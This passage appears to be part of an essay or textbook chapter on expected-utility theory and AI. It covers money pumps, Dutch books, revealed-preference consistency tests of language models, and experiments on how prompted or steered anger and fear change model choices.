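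u(bad) + r(p)·(u(good) − u(bad)),

where the function r represents the agent's attitude to risk. Expected utility is the special case in which r(p) = p. For a cautious agent, r(p) is smaller than p.

Suppose that $5 million has a utility of 1.3, and that r(0.9) = 0.7, r(0.5) = 0.3 and r(0.45) = 0.26. A 90% chance of $5 million is then worth 0.7 × 1.3 = 0.91, less than the 1 for a certain $1 million. A 45% chance of $5 million is worth 0.26 × 1.3 = 0.338, more than the 0.3 for a 50% chance of $1 million. Buchak's rule therefore fits both popular answers while still treating the outcomes as only sums of money. It keeps Completeness and Transitivity but gives up Independence.

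Counting the risk as part of the outcome would make a new rule unnecessary. Yudkowsky grants that people may value feeling certain, but he doubts that a minute of comfort is worth giving up a likely $5 million. He advises asking whether the extra $4 million would improve one's life by at least a ninth as much as the first million, and making both choices accordingly. This is a good reply to someone who takes the safe option in order to feel certain, but it doesn't answer Buchak, whose cautious agent would make the same choices without feeling anything.

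Her agent avoids losing pennies if it sticks to the plan it made before the toss and leaves the switch at "risky". Gustafsson's principle forbids this, because once the coin has landed tails, it shouldn't matter to the choice that it could have landed heads. Thornley also notes that Gustafsson's pumps for the other three axioms assume Completeness, so an agent with incomplete preferences may escape those pumps.

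Another argument for expected utility relies on repetition. Over many independent decisions with moderate stakes, an agent that maximises expected utility will probably achieve a higher total than one that follows any other rule. *Why MEU?* illustrates the limits of this argument with startups that have a 20% chance of returning ten times the investment and otherwise return nothing. An investor who receives £100,000 a year for ten years, and puts each year's money into a new startup, has an 89% chance of ending up with at least the £1 million she would have had by saving it. If she instead reinvests everything she has each year, she loses it all unless she succeeds ten times in a row, so her chance of ruin is above 99.9999%. The argument therefore applies better to an AI system that handles thousands of small refunds than to a person with one chance at a million dollars.

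### Whether advanced AI would avoid exploitation

Even if inconsistency puts an agent at a disadvantage, it doesn't follow that advanced AI systems will be consistent. Bales rejects all three premises of the argument that they will be: that violating any axiom makes an agent exploitable, that artificial general intelligence won't be exploitable, and that knowing such a system maximises expected utility would help us predict its behaviour.

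The claim that violating the axioms makes an agent exploitable fails for Continuity. Suppose an agent would never accept any risk of a disaster, however small, to gain a minor benefit. It will pay a penny to remove a one-in-a-billion risk of the disaster, just as it would to remove a 10% risk. The agent gets a little safety for its penny, so this isn't a guaranteed loss, even if it looks foolish. Advanced AI might also behave this way. A system designed to promote wellbeing might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. If a swindler asked it for £100 to prevent such suffering, it could still refuse, reasoning that he was probably lying and that the £100 would do more to prevent such suffering elsewhere.

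The premise that AI won't be exploitable rests on the expectation that developers and markets will push AI systems to be competent. Bales replies that companies also face strong competitive pressure, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards may keep voting this way because nobody exploits the cycles, or because the advantages of voting outweigh the losses.

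An exploitable AI system loses nothing unless someone knows its preferences, wants to take advantage of them, and has the goods to trade. Consistent preferences wouldn't protect it from fraud, threats or traders with better information. Making preferences consistent also takes effort that developers could put into making the system better at spotting fraud. Comparing every possible option in fine detail to achieve consistency is computationally intractable, and even an approximation takes computing power.

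An AI system that designs its own successor faces a further problem. If it has the travel agent's preferences and builds a successor that ranks A above B and B above C, the successor will pay to get A instead of C. Its maker prefers C to A, so it would see the successor as paying for a worse outcome.

The premise about prediction fails because any behaviour fits some utility function, as Shah's construction showed. Bales thinks we can repair the argument by narrowing down which utility functions an AI system might plausibly have, perhaps by studying current training methods or assuming that the functions are simple. But the prediction then depends on what we know about the system's goals, and that knowledge may be more informative than the expected-utility model.

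Bales concludes that the argument fails, but finds it plausible that pressure to be competent will push AI systems towards behaving like agents that can't be exploited, especially in situations they meet often and where someone is likely to exploit them. Yudkowsky also accepts that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. He suggests that a system much more capable than people may still look consistent to them because they couldn't spot its mistakes. This would justify modelling such a system as a maximiser in its dealings with people, but it gives no assurance about choices they can't check.

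### When an inconsistency counts against an agent

Transitivity has the best support, at least as a rule against cycles. An agent with cyclic preferences will lose money if it compares results two at a time, describes them consistently, and keeps receiving offers. It can avoid the loss by considering all the possible results together, as Ahmed suggests, but a tester can repeat the offers to check whether it does. Researchers have already run money pumps on language models.

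The arguments for Completeness and Independence apply mainly to agents that ignore their past when they choose. Thornley's policy requires an agent to remember what it has turned down, and Buchak's cautious player has to stick to a plan. An AI system that starts each session with no record of the last can do neither across sessions, so inconsistency is more dangerous for it than for a person who can keep notes. Independence has some further support where decisions are small, numerous and unrelated. No argument from guaranteed loss supports Continuity, and Bales suggests keeping it as an assumption that makes the model simpler.

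All of these arguments measure the loss by the agent's own preferences. But the travel agent was spending its customer's money. The customer can object to paying $3 for the room he already had, even if the agent doesn't care about money and has done nothing wrong by its own standards.

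## Testing an AI model for consistent choices

A company that lets an AI agent spend its customers' money would want to find cycles in the agent's preferences before a dealer does. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage aren't a practical test, because they cover preferences over every possible lottery or act, while a tester sees only a limited number of answers. Andrews recommends related theorems that economists and statisticians developed for limited data. Each gives a condition that recorded answers meet if and only if some probabilities, some utility function, or both would fit them. If a model's answers meet the condition, no further check of those answers can show them to be inconsistent.

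These tests work even where nobody knows the right answer, and a language model will answer thousands of questions, enough to exhaust a human volunteer. But the tests can't cover everything. For example, no finite set of choices can violate Continuity, because a violation requires refusing every gamble, however small the risk.

### Setting up the questions

The tester starts by giving the model a role, such as a weather forecaster or a household shopper, and keeps that role the same for a whole batch of questions. Consistency is a requirement on a single agent, and it isn't clear why a model's answers as a cautious pension adviser should fit its answers as a gambler. The tester also has to decide in advance how to describe the outcomes, for example as kilograms of two foods. Otherwise someone could make any set of answers consistent afterwards by describing the outcomes in more detail.

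The next step is to give the model many problems that are logically or arithmetically related in known ways. Andrews suggests that a second model could write these problems, concentrating on the kinds where the first has already made mistakes. He would also word the same problem in several ways and count conflicting answers as a violation. This assumes, in the spirit of Broome's rule, that a change of wording does not justify a different preference.

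A tester who wants to know how a model treats separate customers should put each question in a fresh session, because within one session the model can match its answers to earlier ones. The tester then checks the answers against the axioms, measures how large the violations are, and compares the result with that of a program that chooses at random.

### Betting against a model's probabilities

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.5 to no rain. We can treat each probability as the price at which the model would buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. A bettor sells the model half a ticket on rain and half a ticket on no rain, for 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55. Exactly one of the two events will happen, so she pays out 0.50 and keeps 0.05 whether or not it rains. The two half-tickets add up to a stake of one unit, so her guaranteed profit is 0.05 per unit staked.

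The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a bettor can construct such a Dutch book exactly when no probability distribution fits the stated numbers. The largest profit she can guarantee also measures how far the numbers are from fitting one. Here, at least one of the two probabilities has to change by 0.05 or more, and changing them to 0.55 and 0.45 is enough. For comparison, a program that picked both numbers at random between 0 and 1 would lose about 0.17 per unit on average.

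Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, ran this test on fifteen models. They showed each model a company's last 60 daily share returns and asked how probable it was that the next day's return would fall in one of four ranges, or in a combination of ranges. They asked fourteen such questions, each in a separate session. In one case, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to one or the other, although the first two add up to 0.7833. A bettor would be sure to gain about 0.011 by buying a third of a ticket on each of the separate events and selling a third of a ticket on the combination.

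GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model released in August 2025, was the most coherent of the fifteen. Its average loss was 0.002 per unit staked, which is small but about forty times what rounding could explain. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with a loss of 0.199, only a little better than the 0.25 that a program would lose by answering 0.5 to all fourteen questions. The rest fell in between, including much newer systems such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so newer, more capable models were not always more coherent. The test covers only one kind of forecast, and the order of the models might change with other prompts.

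Coherent forecasts can still be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150%, which is absurd but perfectly coherent. But among the models they tested, those with more coherent forecasts tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation was 0.91, although the models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence.

### Choices from a budget

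The second test concerns preferences. Suppose a model acts as a shopper with 9 to spend on rice and beans. When rice costs 1 per kilogram and beans cost 2, it buys 1 kg of rice and 4 kg of beans. When the prices are swapped, it buys 4 kg of rice and 1 kg of beans.

Each basket cost 9 when the model bought it. But at the first prices, the second basket would have cost only 4 + 2 = 6. The model could have bought that basket and spent the remaining 3 on more of both foods. If it prefers more food to less, it must strictly prefer the first basket to the second. At the second prices, the first basket would have cost 6, so by the same reasoning it must strictly prefer the second to the first. No utility function that assigns higher utility to more food can fit both choices.

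The general condition, which economists call the generalised axiom of revealed preference, also rules out contradictions across longer chains of purchases. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that purchases satisfy it exactly when some utility function of this kind fits them.

Afriat also proposed a measure of how serious a violation is, the critical cost efficiency index. We treat the basket a shopper bought as preferred to another only if the other would have cost no more than a fraction e of what she spent. The index is the highest value of e below which all the contradictions disappear. In this example, each rejected basket would have cost 6 when the shopper spent 9, so the contradiction disappears once e is below 2/3, and the index is 2/3. A fully consistent shopper has an index of 1. *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions* (2023) interprets the index as meaning that the shopper maximises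 her preferences as if she had only that fraction of her income.

The index can equal 1 even when the choices contradict each other, if a rejected basket would have cost exactly as much as the chosen one. Andrews shows that drawing the prices at random makes such ties practically impossible. Other measures are based on how much money a dealer could extract from the model. In our example, the dealer could buy each basket at the prices where it costs 6 and sell it to the model at the prices where the model pays 9, making 6 on sales of 18. These measures can jump when a choice changes only slightly, so they are awkward to use in training.

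Passing the test with only two purchases would be very weak evidence that a model chooses consistently. If a program spent its 9 at random, with every affordable split equally likely, its choices would be inconsistent only if it bought less than 3 kg of rice at the first prices and less than 3 kg of beans at the second. Each has a chance of one third, so the program would pass eight times out of nine.

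In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore had each subject make 25 purchases and simulated random shoppers with the same kind of budgets. One of their measures was the share of real subjects who pass minus the share of random shoppers who pass. If 95% of real subjects passed the rice and beans test, for example, this measure would be only about 6 percentage points, because 89% of random shoppers would pass.

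The study tested GPT-3.5 on decisions about risk, spending over time, sharing money with others, and food. According to Andrews, the model's average consistency index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than that of people in comparable experiments. GPT-3.5 is now an old model. Andrews also notes that each problem involved only two goods, and he expects harder problems with more goods to expose more violations.

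### Passing without wanting anything

A program that always spends half its budget on each of two goods makes consistent choices. With 9 to spend, it buys 4.5 kg of rice and 2.25 kg of beans at the first prices, and the reverse at the second. At either set of prices, the other basket would have cost 11.25, more than its budget, so the two choices don't contradict each other. More purchases wouldn't produce a contradiction, because spending half on each good always maximises the amount of rice multiplied by the amount of beans. The program has an efficiency index of 1, higher than most people's, but it only halves its budget, and would do the same if the goods were rice and gravel.

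A high index is therefore weak evidence that a model has goals in any richer sense, and no evidence that its goals are good. An AI pension adviser that put every client's savings into one company's shares would also have an index of 1. Andrews accepts this, and proposes consistency tests only as a supplement to other ways of evaluating and training models. A developer who trained a model only for consistency might produce something like the half-and-half program.

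We could distinguish this program from a shopper who cares about food by changing something that matters to the shopper without changing the prices. For instance, if we say the beans are of poor quality, the shopper should buy fewer, but the program will make the same choices as before.

### Whether larger models have utility functions

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues reported that language models form more coherent preferences as they become more capable. They asked models to choose between pairs of statements describing possible states of the world, and checked whether a single utility function could account for the answers. They concluded that value systems emerge in large models without anyone designing them, and that some of these values are undesirable.

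*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 and also found their choices mostly consistent. The only violations of Transitivity came from the versions trained to follow instructions and hold conversations.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed set of choices. They think it is better to test whether the model's preferences extend to new cases. If a model prefers a good generator to a bicycle, it should also prefer an excellent generator to the same bicycle.

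They took statements from the *Utility Engineering* experiments and varied one desirable or undesirable feature of each to make a set of seven versions, ordered from worst to best. They removed the sets whose order was doubtful, which left 100. They then compared every version with 30 other statements, twenty times each. A set passed against one of those statements if its better versions never won less often than its worse ones.

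The average pass rate across sixteen model configurations was 59.5%, ranging from 10.1% for a GLM-4.5 model without the usual later training to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on. When Ajayi and colleagues asked models to choose directly between two versions of the same statement, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average, so the failures didn't come from confusion about which versions were better.

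Larger models didn't reliably do better. GPT-5.4 Mini passed more often than the larger standard GPT-5.4, both without reasoning (54.1% against 41.3%) and with it (74.3% against 58.6%). Reasoning helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4, in line with what Tak and colleagues found for the four axioms, but it lowered the pass rate of GLM-4.5 Hybrid from 79.5% to 70.7%.

The pass rate can make a model look less consistent than it is. A set fails if a version wins just one trial fewer than the version ranked below it, even if the model's choices otherwise follow the right order. Seven different win rates in random order would pass only once in 5,040 tries on average, so even a pass rate of 10.1% is far above chance. Ajayi and colleagues also found that, in about 95% of cases, a version's quality helped to predict choices they had set aside. This suggests that the models respond to quality, though not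 in a fully orderly way.

The pass rate can also make a model look more consistent than it is. A model that ignored the statements' content and always picked whichever came first would score 100%. Each statement comes first in half the trials, so every version would win ten times out of twenty, and the win rate would never fall as the versions improved. Claude Opus 4.6's win rates were notably flat. That may be reasonable, since even the best version of a small benefit might never beat an enormous one, but such a one-sided comparison gives an inconsistent model few chances to fail.

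The prompts also demanded an answer of "A" or "B", so these experiments can't show whether a model's preferences satisfy Completeness. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that some of the remaining inconsistency comes from models reacting differently to the wording of the statements in each comparison.

They found the most failures on religion and personal freedom, and suggest that the models may be reproducing real disagreements in their training text. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because only one of the 100 sets was about religion and only three were about personal freedom.

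### Acting on one's own probabilities

A model might have coherent probabilities and consistent preferences but fail to combine them when it makes choices. Andrews also describes a test for this. The model divides money between assets that pay out in different circumstances, and the tester checks whether one set of probabilities and one utility function fit all its purchases. As far as he knows, nobody has run the test on language models.

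Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, came close with a simpler experiment. They offered models contracts to solve programming tasks, with $1 for success and a $1 penalty for failure. Before deciding, the model had to estimate its probability p of success. An agent that cares only about the average amount of money it makes should accept whenever

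p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1 = 2p − 1

is above zero, which means whenever p is above one half.

Each of the 512 trials consisted of nine contracts in a row, and the model could see how its earlier attempts had turned out. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of solving each one. The model would therefore earn nothing on average if it accepted every contract, but an average of 50 cents per contract if it always knew which tasks it could solve.

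The models' decisions roughly fitted expected-utility maximisation, given their own estimates, but every model overestimated its chances of success. With an estimated 80% chance of success, the expected profit on a contract is 60 cents, so accepting is rational on that estimate, but on these tasks a model that accepted would make nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective after feedback on its failures. By the fifth contract it was accepting only about half the time, which raised its profits. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and continued to make almost nothing.

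This was a lenient test of rationality. The only outcomes were gaining $1, losing $1 and declining, so under any utility function that increases with money, a model accepts if p is above some cut-off and declines otherwise. Barkan and colleagues estimated the utility functions from the same decisions they were assessing, so a model could pass with any cut-off it applied consistently. The result still shows that the models' stated probabilities were related to their decisions, which isn't guaranteed. Andrews cites work by Yamin and colleagues (2026) in which models' stated probabilities did not fully explain their choices.

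Many agents follow expected utility only approximately, and a pass or fail verdict doesn't record how closely. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, proposes a graded measure, written α. If an agent has two options, A and B, the odds that it chooses A are

P(A) / P(B) = exp(α·(EU(A) − EU(B))).

When α is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as α grows, it comes closer to always choosing the option with the higher expected utility. When α is 10, the agent chooses A about 73% of the time if A's expected utility is higher by 0.1, and about 98% of the time if it is higher by 0.4. The agent should therefore make frequent mistakes only when the options differ little in expected utility.

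Helzner tried the method on two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models chose which insurance claims to investigate and which bets to take on urns whose contents were only partly specified. He varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, to see whether α changed systematically. He detected a systematic change in two of the four combinations of model and task.

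His method estimates α much better than it estimates the model's beliefs and utilities. A model may send a claim for investigation because it assigns fraud a high probability, or because it assigns fraud a low probability but missing it a very low utility. With realistic amounts of data, many combinations of beliefs and utilities fit the model's choices almost equally well. We could therefore find that a model comes close to maximising expected utility without learning much about its beliefs or utilities.

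### Other tests with "rationality" in the title

Some benchmarks of "rationality" measure something quite different from consistent choice. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines tests from six fields, including logic problems with correct answers and a questionnaire designed to measure how much people enjoy thinking. In its single-round prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players gains by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray than if neither does, a model gets a higher rationality score for betraying more often. A model with a consistent taste for fairness, such as the one Fehr and Schmidt describe, would lose marks here without violating any axiom.

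Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, fix the utility function from outside, much as Russell and Norvig's textbook does. They measure irrationality as the gap in utility between a model's answers and the best answers. In mathematics, a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, so the measure is the proportion of wrong answers. In conversation, they treat a stronger model's answers as the ideal and have another model judge. One small Llama model fell short by 0.12 when it judged its own answers and by 0.22 when an outside model judged them. These are useful measures of performance, but a model can score badly on them and still choose with perfect consistency.

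### Why a model might fail

The simplest explanation for an inconsistency is noise. An agent with consistent preferences that sometimes picks the wrong option by accident will occasionally produce a cycle, especially among options it finds almost equally good. The tester can check for this by repeating the questions and averaging the answers. When Andrews and Sarkar did this with GPT-OSS-120B, 95% of its answers were the same in all five rounds, so averaging reduced the losses only modestly. Most of the model's incoherence was therefore systematic.

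Wording mattered much more. Andrews and Sarkar added short notes from the person requesting the forecast, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" or a remark about having had coffee. Most of the notes increased incoherence, in the worst cases about tenfold. The largest increases came when the person mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was around 70% or said they felt really optimistic.

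A number like 70% in a note might make a model's probabilities inconsistent. Suppose a model would otherwise give 0.6 to rain and 0.4 to no rain, but moves each answer halfway towards 0.7 because the same note comes with both questions. It then gives 0.65 and 0.55, which add up to 1.20. If the model buys a bet on each outcome at those prices, and the winning bet pays 1, the seller makes a certain profit of 0.20.

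Even relevant help can make a model's forecasts less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts were more coherent when they told it how often past returns had fallen in each range. But its forecasts became much less coherent when they instructed it to count the returns itself, start from those proportions and then use its judgement. Adding a news headline about the company also made the forecasts worse.

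Asking all fourteen questions at once brought the largest improvement, reducing the incoherence to about the level of rounding error. This suggests that GPT-OSS-120B could make its forecasts consistent when it produced them together. Whether its inconsistency across separate questions is a fault depends on how people will use the model. An analyst who always asks for the full set of forecasts would see little of the problem, but a service that answers one customer at a time could quote customers conflicting prices.

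*LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* makes the much stronger claim that predicting the next word guarantees incoherent probabilities and intransitive preferences. Even if this is true, it does not establish how large the violations will be on the questions that matter to a particular user. In Andrews and Sarkar's experiments, the violations ranged from almost nothing to a fifth of the stake.

A change of role can also make a model's choices contradict each other, even when each choice is sensible. Suppose the model bought mostly beans while playing a shopper who loves beans, and mostly rice while playing one who loves rice. Each shopper's choices are consistent, and the contradiction appears only when we combine their purchases. The same problem can arise if we record an insulted man's choices before and after an hour of brooding without noting his mood.

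But fixing the role doesn't guarantee consistency. Andrews reports that Wen (2025) gave models roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" and found that they satisfied the axiom for budget choices much less often than without a role. If a single persona's answers contradict each other, the model can't be excused for playing different people. A company that plans to give its shopping agent a persona should test the agent with that persona, because a good result for the model without one may not carry over.

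Whether the inconsistency comes from noise or from wording matters to a developer who wants to fix it, because averaging several answers helps with noise but not with a consistent reaction to wording. It matters less to a customer who stands to lose money. Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) used the incoherent probabilities and intransitive preferences of language models to construct Dutch books and money pumps against them. A dealer can usually choose how to phrase his offers, so he may still be able to exploit an inconsistency that appears only under certain wordings.

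## Experiments on anger in language models

Researchers test whether anger changes a language model's choices by asking the model how it feels, telling it to act angry, or adding an anger-linked vector to its internal activations. These experiments provide evidence about the model's behaviour, including any statement that an unfair act upsets it, and about its internal representations. None of them tests for feelings, because a model might behave as an angry person would, or contain a pattern of activation that represents anger and influences its output, without feeling anything.

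### Paying to punish unfairness to someone else

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 language-model agents with 1,159 adults in a game about punishment. One player divides 30 points between himself and a second player, who has to accept. The split is either equal or favours the divider, from 16:14 to 20:10. An observer with 10 points can let the split stand, or give up between 0 and 9 points to cut the divider's earnings to zero. The second player's points stay the same either way. The observer meets new players in every round, so punishing doesn't earn her a reputation.

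The agents ran on old models: GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. The most recent version dates from May 2025. Each agent received one human participant's age, gender and scores on five psychological questionnaires. Before and after each choice, people and agents rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt, and how intensely, on scales from −100 to 100.

All four models punished more often than people did. Liu and colleagues report odds ratios of 11.7 for o3-mini, 34.8 for GPT-3.5 and 44.9 for DeepSeek-R1. If people punished half the time in a given situation, those ratios would mean that the models punished about 92%, 97% and 98% of the time. The ratio printed for DeepSeek-V3, 8.4, doesn't match the regression coefficient beside it, so the size of the difference between that model and people is unclear.

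People punished more as the split became more unfair and less as punishment became more expensive. Each additional 2.9 points of cost reduced their odds of punishing by a little over half. The models' punishment rates jumped between the equal split and 16:14, then stayed at about the same level through 20:10. Cost generally affected the models less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 punished more when it had to pay more. The two models that reason before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive to cost than the other two, but still less sensitive than people.

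Nine points were worth only 0.09 yuan (about one US cent) to a human participant and nothing to a model. A model that ignored the cost was therefore ignoring only a number in its instructions.

Reported feelings were more strongly correlated with punishment in most of the models than in people. For unfair splits, after controlling for cost, the correlation between pleasantness and punishment was −0.73 for o3-mini, −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1, −0.44 for DeepSeek-V3, −0.19 for people and −0.10 for GPT-3.5. A negative correlation means that worse feelings went with more punishment. The profiles may explain part of this, because one of the questionnaires measured sensitivity to injustice, and a high score cues a model both to report strong feelings and to punish.

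### A utility function for the punisher

Punishing every unfair split, however many points it takes, fits a simple utility function, even though it may look like blind rage. Suppose the observer's utility is the points she keeps, minus K if an unfair split stands. Letting it stand is worth 10 − K, and giving up c points to punish it is worth 10 − c, so she punishes whenever K is greater than c. If K is more than 9, she punishes unfair splits at every value of c in the game. She never gives up points to punish an equal split, because K is subtracted only for unfair ones.

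Disliking inequality would not be enough to produce this behaviour. Suppose the split is 16:14 and punishment costs 9. The observer starts with 10 points, 6 behind the divider and 4 behind the other player. If she pays, she has 1 point, which puts her 13 behind the other player and 1 ahead of the divider. She has lost points and fallen further behind overall, so paying lowers her utility under Fehr and Schmidt's function, extended to three players by averaging the gaps, however much she dislikes inequality. A model that pays 9 here must place some value on punishing unfairness itself.

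GPT-3.5's response to the cost of punishment is harder to reconcile with expected-utility rationality. An observer who gives up 8 points to punish a split but refuses to give up 2 to punish the same split must prefer the more costly punishment. That preference makes sense only if she values the sacrifice or would rather have fewer points.

The game is only a weak test of expected utility because every option had a certain result. A tester could add chance by offering a punishment that works half the time. Paying c for it is worthwhile if c is less than K/2, so a model that pays 9 for certain punishment should also pay 4 for an even chance of it. The tester could also raise the observer's endowment and the price until the model stops paying. A model that stopped at 30 points would have a strong but limited preference for punishment. If it kept paying at any price, it would look more like the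 man who would take revenge no matter what he lost.

### When a question about feelings changes the choice

In a second study, Liu and colleagues left out the questions about feelings. Comparing the two versions, they found that merely asking about feelings increased punishment. The questions roughly doubled the odds of punishment among people, had about the same effect on o3-mini, and had a larger effect on the other three models.

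Suppose a model lets a 17:13 split stand when punishing it would mean giving up 5 points, but punishes the same split for the same 5 points after reporting its feelings. No single utility function over points and punishment fits both choices, because the outcomes on offer are identical. The model should punish both times if punishing is worth more than 5 points to it, and neither time if it is worth less. Random mistakes don't explain a systematic difference either, because they should be no more likely to favour punishment when the model is asked about its feelings.

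We could make the choices consistent by counting the question as part of the outcome. Letting a split stand after saying one is upset would then be a different outcome from letting it stand without saying anything. A person might care about this difference, since someone who says they are outraged and then does nothing may look like a hypocrite. It is less clear that this reason applies to a model playing with anonymous strangers.

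Another possibility is that the question changes what the model believes. Sen's guest stayed at home because she learned something about her host from the offer of cocaine. Likewise, the model may infer from a question about feelings that the prompt's author wants an emotional response. A model that aims to give the expected answer would then choose differently even though its preferences are the same.

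Liu and colleagues favour a third explanation, that the models' decisions come from an intermediate emotional state. They argue that the experiment rules out a link merely inherited from training text, but this seems too strong. Training text contains many stories in which people say they are outraged and then punish someone, so a model that has just written down a very negative feeling may continue in the same way. The written report could lead the model to punish whether or not it was in an emotional state beforehand.

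A control condition would help to separate these explanations. Some human participants solved simple sums and marked the answers on the same kind of grid. This didn't increase punishment, so the effect in people came from the question about feelings rather than from filling in a grid. But Liu and colleagues report this comparison only for people. One useful control for models would ask about feelings towards something irrelevant, such as the weather, and another would ask the model to predict how someone else would feel.

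### Testing the axioms under emotion steering

The question about feelings could have changed the models' preferences or interfered with their ability to choose consistently. Tak and colleagues set out to distinguish these effects. They tested models on all four axioms, with and without an added emotion:

- For Completeness, they asked each question twice with the options in opposite orders, and counted indecision or a changed answer as a violation.
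- For Transitivity, they asked for all three comparisons among three options and looked for cycles. One set compared telling a life-saving lie, staying silent and telling a fatal truth.
- For Continuity, they offered $20 for certain against a lottery between $30 and $10, raising the chance of $30 from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. A model passed if it switched to the lottery once and didn't switch back.
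- For Independence, they checked whether mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery reversed the model's preference.

The Continuity test can't detect a violation of Continuity, because no finite set of questions can. An agent that refused any risk of getting only $10 would violate Continuity but still pass, because it would switch only once, at 100%. A model that switches back and forth fails because it sometimes treats a higher chance of $30 as worse, which conflicts with Independence rather than Continuity.

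Models followed the axioms more often when they reasoned before answering. Tak and colleagues conclude that economic experiments on models without reasoning have little foundation, because those models often lack stable preferences to measure. They therefore focused on a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, when they added emotions.

They did this in two ways. In the first, the prompt told the model to pretend to feel an emotion and described the feeling, with words such as "highly" setting its strength. The second left the prompt alone and changed the model's activations. If h is the list of numbers that represents the text so far at some layer of the network, they replaced it with

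h + β·v/‖v‖,

where v is a direction that separates emotional text from neutral text, ‖v‖ is its length, and β sets the strength.

Both methods reduced compliance modestly, and stronger steering reduced it more. Loewenstein argued that strong emotion disrupts choice, which would lower compliance. In Hermalin and Isen's model, emotion only changes what the agent values, so a steered model should be as consistent as before. Tak and colleagues take the fall as evidence of partial disruption, but because it was small, they treat steered models as approximately rational agents with altered preferences.

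This is weak evidence about anger in particular, since the scores are averages over anger, joy, sadness and fear. The prompt in the Continuity and Independence tests also included an instruction to maximise the model's money, which may conflict with the instruction to pretend to be angry. If the model followed one instruction on some questions and the other on the rest, its answers would look disrupted, even though it was only unsure which instruction took priority.

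A cleaner test would use anger alone, leave out the instruction about money, and check the calm and angry answers separately for consistency. If each set is consistent but the two conflict when combined, anger has changed the model's preferences. If the angry answers conflict with one another much more than the calm ones do, anger has disrupted those preferences.

### Gambling at unfavourable odds

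Tak and colleagues also offered Qwen3-4B a series of choices between a sure sum and a gamble. Without an added emotion, the model almost always took whichever paid more on average. When the prompt told it to be angry, it gambled more, even where the gamble paid less on average. Fear had the opposite effect, and a prompt for even mild fear stopped the model from gambling at all. Psychologists have found that anger and fear shift people's choices in the same directions, but the shifts in the prompted model were often extreme.

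It can be rational to take a gamble that pays less on average than a sure sum. One choice of the kind used in the experiments is between a certain $50 and a 45% chance of $94, which pays $42.30 on average. For an agent whose utility is the square of the money it receives, the certain $50 is worth 2,500 and the gamble is worth 0.45 × 8,836 ≈ 3,976, so it should gamble. Anger could have given the model similar preferences.

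To tell a changed taste from disrupted choice, we can look at how the model responds as the odds change. Tak and colleagues fitted the curve

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(τ·D + b))),

where D is the gamble's average payout minus the sure sum. A liking for gambling raises b. If τ is 1 and b is 5, the model usually gambles unless that costs it more than $5 on average. Disruption lowers τ, which corresponds to α in Helzner's measure, so that the odds matter less.

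Emotional prompts shifted the curve and also made it much flatter, which suggests both a change of taste and a weaker response to the odds. Vectors had a smaller and less reliable effect on the model's choices but left it responding to the odds, which looks more like a change of taste. However, some of the flattening may come from combining choices made at different stakes. The sure sums ranged from $10 to $100. An agent that took any gamble worth at least 90% of the sure sum would give up as much as $1 when that sum was $10, and $10 when it was $100. If we combined all its choices into one curve, it would look insensitive to the odds even though it always followed the same rule. Fitting a separate curve for each sum would avoid this problem.

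The models' written reasoning suggests another explanation for the effect of prompts, which is that a prompted model may be playing the part of an angry person. Tak and colleagues asked the larger Qwen3-8B to choose between $20 and $30. It picked $30 both in its ordinary state and with an anger vector added. When the prompt told it to be angry, it considered how an angry person might react, decided that such a person might be too upset to care, and answered that it was indifferent. If it was trying to play the part convincingly, that may have been a suitable answer. The same could be true of a prompted model that gambles at bad odds, so its choices may be better evidence of what it believes about anger than of how anger affects it.

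In one example, the effect of a fear vector looks more like disrupted reasoning than a change in preferences. Qwen3-8B had to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. Its reasoning became confused about whether to pick the better or the worse option, repeated itself, and eventually ended with $100 today. A change in how much the model valued money or safety would not explain why it misread the question.

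The opposite effects of fear and anger also make *Outraged AI* harder to interpret. The punishing agents rated only pleasantness and intensity, and both anger and fear are unpleasant and intense, so those ratings alone can't establish that a model was reporting outrage. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, add a third dimension, the sense of being in control, which is usually higher in anger than in fear. They steered all three dimensions inside Qwen3-8B and found that an emotion's effect did not simply increase with its strength. Some emotional states improved the model's performance and safety, and the effects accumulated in tasks with many steps.

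### Anger in a game that rewards learning

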